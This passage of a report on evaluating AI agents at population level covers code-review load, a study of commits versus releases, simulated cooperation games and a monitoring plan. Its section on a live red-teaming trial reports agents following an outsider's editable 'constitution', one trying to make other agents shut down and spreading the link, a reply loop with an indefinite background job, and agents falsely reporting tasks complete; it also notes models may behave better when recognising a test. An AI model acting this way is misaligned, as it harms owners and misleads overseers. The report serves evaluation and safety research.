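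Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In He and colleagues' company the number of rounds did not differ, but AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to approval. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in open-source projects, most pull requests written jointly by a human and an AI received no explicit review before they were closed. About two thirds of these came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Light review may have been reasonable if the changes were trivial, so the missing reviews alone don't show that anyone was worse off.

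### When more code does not become more software

Gains can also disappear before they reach the final product, without harming anyone. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. Using the earlier year avoids comparing adopters with hidden AI users and keeps the comparison group away from the adopters' effects on shared reviewers, though other things may have changed in a year.

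The headline result is that three generations of tools together raised the number of *commits*, the bundles of changes that programmers record as they work, by 180 per cent, but raised finished releases by only 30 per cent. The 30 per cent figure covers only the two older generations, because the newest, agents that work unattended, can't publish a release. The two older generations raised commits by about 140 per cent, still far more than they raised releases.

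Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. A standard formula of this type, with their estimates and with every quantity starting at 1, is

output = (0.75 × input⁻³ + 0.25 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from their estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one ingredient can replace the other. At 0.25 they replace each other badly. Even if the input grows without limit, output can't exceed 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59 times its old level, until people put in more effort. Applying the formula stage by stage to the earliest tools, which only completed lines as the programmer typed, gives a fairly close match:

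| Stage | Measured gain | Gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting point) |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

The researchers chose the two parameters to fit these same five gains, so the match is less impressive than it looks. It still shows that ordinary bottlenecks are enough to produce the pattern.

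The gap between commits and releases is not evidence of collective harm. It arises within each developer's own work, so it would appear even with a single developer, and releases still rose. The researchers' data on four app marketplaces come closer to a population-level outcome. The number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not, and a larger share of them failed to attract even a modest audience. If developers are competing for a fixed amount of users' attention, each new app may succeed partly at another's expense, as with the booking agents. But the new apps may be worse, or users may need more time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. To show harm, an evaluator would have to find that established developers lost income, or that users took longer to find a good app.

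### A live trial with six agents

Field records show the results of many interactions but rarely how an interaction went wrong. Researchers can observe this in a small live trial. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on two chat servers. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer, an email account, persistent memory and free use of the command line. For two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

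Several of the failures could happen only with more than one agent. In one test, a researcher who owned neither of two agents told them to answer each other's messages and add a follow-up question each time. They kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, or roughly 45,000 words. One agent also set up a recurring job to check for new messages indefinitely. Each reply was harmless by itself and the total was small, but the conversation had no end point and someone other than the researcher was paying for it.

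An earlier incident had looked like the same fault. The owner panicked and shut down one of the agents, and the researchers discovered only afterwards that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages. Without a record of who started each exchange, an evaluator can easily blame the agents for a loop that a person is keeping going.

Unsafe instructions also spread. An outsider persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The outsider could still edit the document, and later added a holiday on which Ash was to make other agents shut down. Ash tried to do this. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked, which gave the outsider a way to influence that agent too.

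Contact between agents sometimes helped. When a researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. The two then read each other's summaries of the day. Doug warned that the request resembled an attempt at manipulation, and Mira adopted a more cautious policy. In another test, both agents correctly rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. But both had checked by contacting the account that the email said was compromised, so their agreement was less reassuring than it seemed.

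Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, which takes only one clear example. They did not try to estimate how common the failures are, and their trial would be a poor basis for an estimate because the researchers were looking for failures, people started most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. Some failures also had little to do with the population. For example, one researcher overloaded an owner's email server with about ten messages carrying large attachments, an attack that would have worked against a single agent.

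The trial is useful to an evaluator of shared resources mainly because it reveals what a simulation leaves out. A simulated fishery has no background jobs that keep running after everyone has forgotten them, and no documents through which one agent's instructions reach another. The trial also tests the evaluator's methods of measurement. In several cases the agents reported a task as complete when it was not, so an evaluator has to check the state of the system directly instead of relying on the agents' reports.

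### How far simulated games predict real use

The standard games are simple compared with this messy trial. In the games that Willis and colleagues used, a player can only cooperate or defect, can't send messages and sees only how many others cooperated. Because the games are textbook dilemmas, a language model's training data probably includes a lot about public goods games, and the model may repeat an answer from that data instead of the one it would give to an owner with money at stake. It may also recognise the situation as a test and behave better than it would in use.

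The lack of institutions is a more serious objection, as the software company shows. A simulation with a fixed number of reviewers and no other way to approve a change would have predicted an ever-growing queue. The managers instead introduced automated review and automatic approval, and most changes still went through. The strain led to less thorough checking, which the simulation would not have measured because nobody in it could check less thoroughly.

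Willis and colleagues defend simple games on the ground that they separate a model's strategic reasoning from its ability to handle a complicated environment. If an agent overuses a realistic booking system, the cause might be a selfish strategy or a misread menu. With only two actions, the researchers can also examine a strategy completely. In a four-player game of seven rounds, between zero and three opponents can cooperate in each round, so the number of histories a program might face before choosing a move is

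1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁶ = 5,461

The researchers ran every program against every history, but a realistic environment has far too many histories to do this. Simple games also take little compute to run. The researchers don't claim to forecast real use, and they call their study of users who copy one another "structural rather than predictive".

This is a good defence of games for comparing models under the same rules, or rules under the same model, but it doesn't answer the worry about recognition. If only one of two models recognises the game, the comparison between them is wrong too. Writing strategies as programs helps a little, since a program can't detect a test while it runs unless its code checks for one, but the model may still have recognised the game when it wrote the program. An evaluator can check for recognition by taking situations from deployed agents' records and presenting each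 one twice, as a game and as an ordinary work request with the same consequences. Some difference is likely even without recognition, because framing affects behaviour. If the difference is large enough to change which model looks safer, a release decision should not rest on the game's ranking.

The more direct test is to check a prediction against what happens. Before a staged launch, the evaluator could simulate several versions of the timetable assistant, rank them by the number of refusals they cause, and then try each version in a different set of towns. Ranking three versions correctly is weak evidence, because a random guess would do so one time in six. With five versions, the chance is 1 in 120. The simulation may get the order right but the amounts wrong, for example by predicting that refusals start at 58 eager assistants when they start at 40. The evaluator can then correct the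 simulation, but has to test it again on new towns.

### Public institutes and current practice

Government bodies have begun to pay attention to interacting agents. Reid and colleagues, writing for Australia's AI Safety Institute in August 2026, say their proposed controls depend on closing gaps in method, including one in multi-agent evaluation. They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, which found that interactions between agents add to the risks posed by single agents. Shapira and colleagues report that the US standards agency NIST announced an initiative on AI agents in February 2026 that prioritises identity, authorisation and security.

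Those priorities would help with the measurement problem but not solve it. If every agent had a reliable identity, the operator of a timetable service could tell whose assistants were using the credits, but somebody would still have to add up the use and decide how much is too much.

Developers could report population-level results in the *system card*, the document that many of them publish with a new model. These results would be useful to outsiders if developers stated which other agents were in the test, how large the groups were, how many runs collapsed and what happened to people without agents. Saying only that the model "cooperates well with other agents" would not be enough, since agents that fix prices also cooperate well.

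### A monitoring plan

After release, the evaluator needs to notice damage early enough for someone to prevent more of it. A monitoring plan has to name an indicator, the person who watches it, the value that triggers a response, and the response. The table gives such a plan for the timetable service with 100 assistants.

| Indicator | Who watches it | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits left at 7 a.m. | Maintainers | Below 2,500 on two days running | Maintainers limit each assistant to 100 requests a day |
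| Refused requests from people without assistants | Maintainers | More than 40 in a day | Developers switch off advance fetching |
| Number of assistants in use | Developers | 110 | Both sides agree on new capacity or a lower limit |
| Maintainers' working hours | Maintainers | 20 per cent above the level before the assistants | Developers pay towards the extra work |

The thresholds follow from the service's capacity. Other people need 2,000 credits a day, which leaves 10,000 for assistants, or 100 each. The first threshold is 2,500 instead of 2,000 so that the maintainers can act before anyone is refused service. The third is needed because even assistants that make only 80 requests each use all 10,000 credits once there are 125 of them, and maintainers who waited for refusals would have no time to add capacity.

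A threshold close to normal conditions causes false alarms. If ordinary variation takes the morning balance below 2,500 on 5 per cent of days, a rule based on a single day would give about 18 false alarms a year. Requiring two days in a row would reduce this to about one if the days are independent. But busy days often come together, so the maintainers should check the rule against past records.

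The hardest part is often finding someone who can both see the problem and act on it. Suppose three developers supply the 100 assistants. Even if every assistant is eager, each developer sees only its own traffic, about a third of the pool, and would reasonably conclude that it was doing no harm. The maintainers see the total but can't change how the assistants work. The developers and maintainers need to agree before launch on a limit for the total and on how to divide any reduction.

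For code review, He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. People start working towards whatever target is set, so a company that watched only the length of its review queue could shorten it by approving everything.

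A plan should also specify when a restriction ends. Once the morning balance has stayed above 2,500 for a month, the maintainers could raise the limit by five requests a day in a few randomly chosen weeks and leave it unchanged in the others. This would restore some access for the assistants' users, and comparing the weeks would show how much more use the service can handle.
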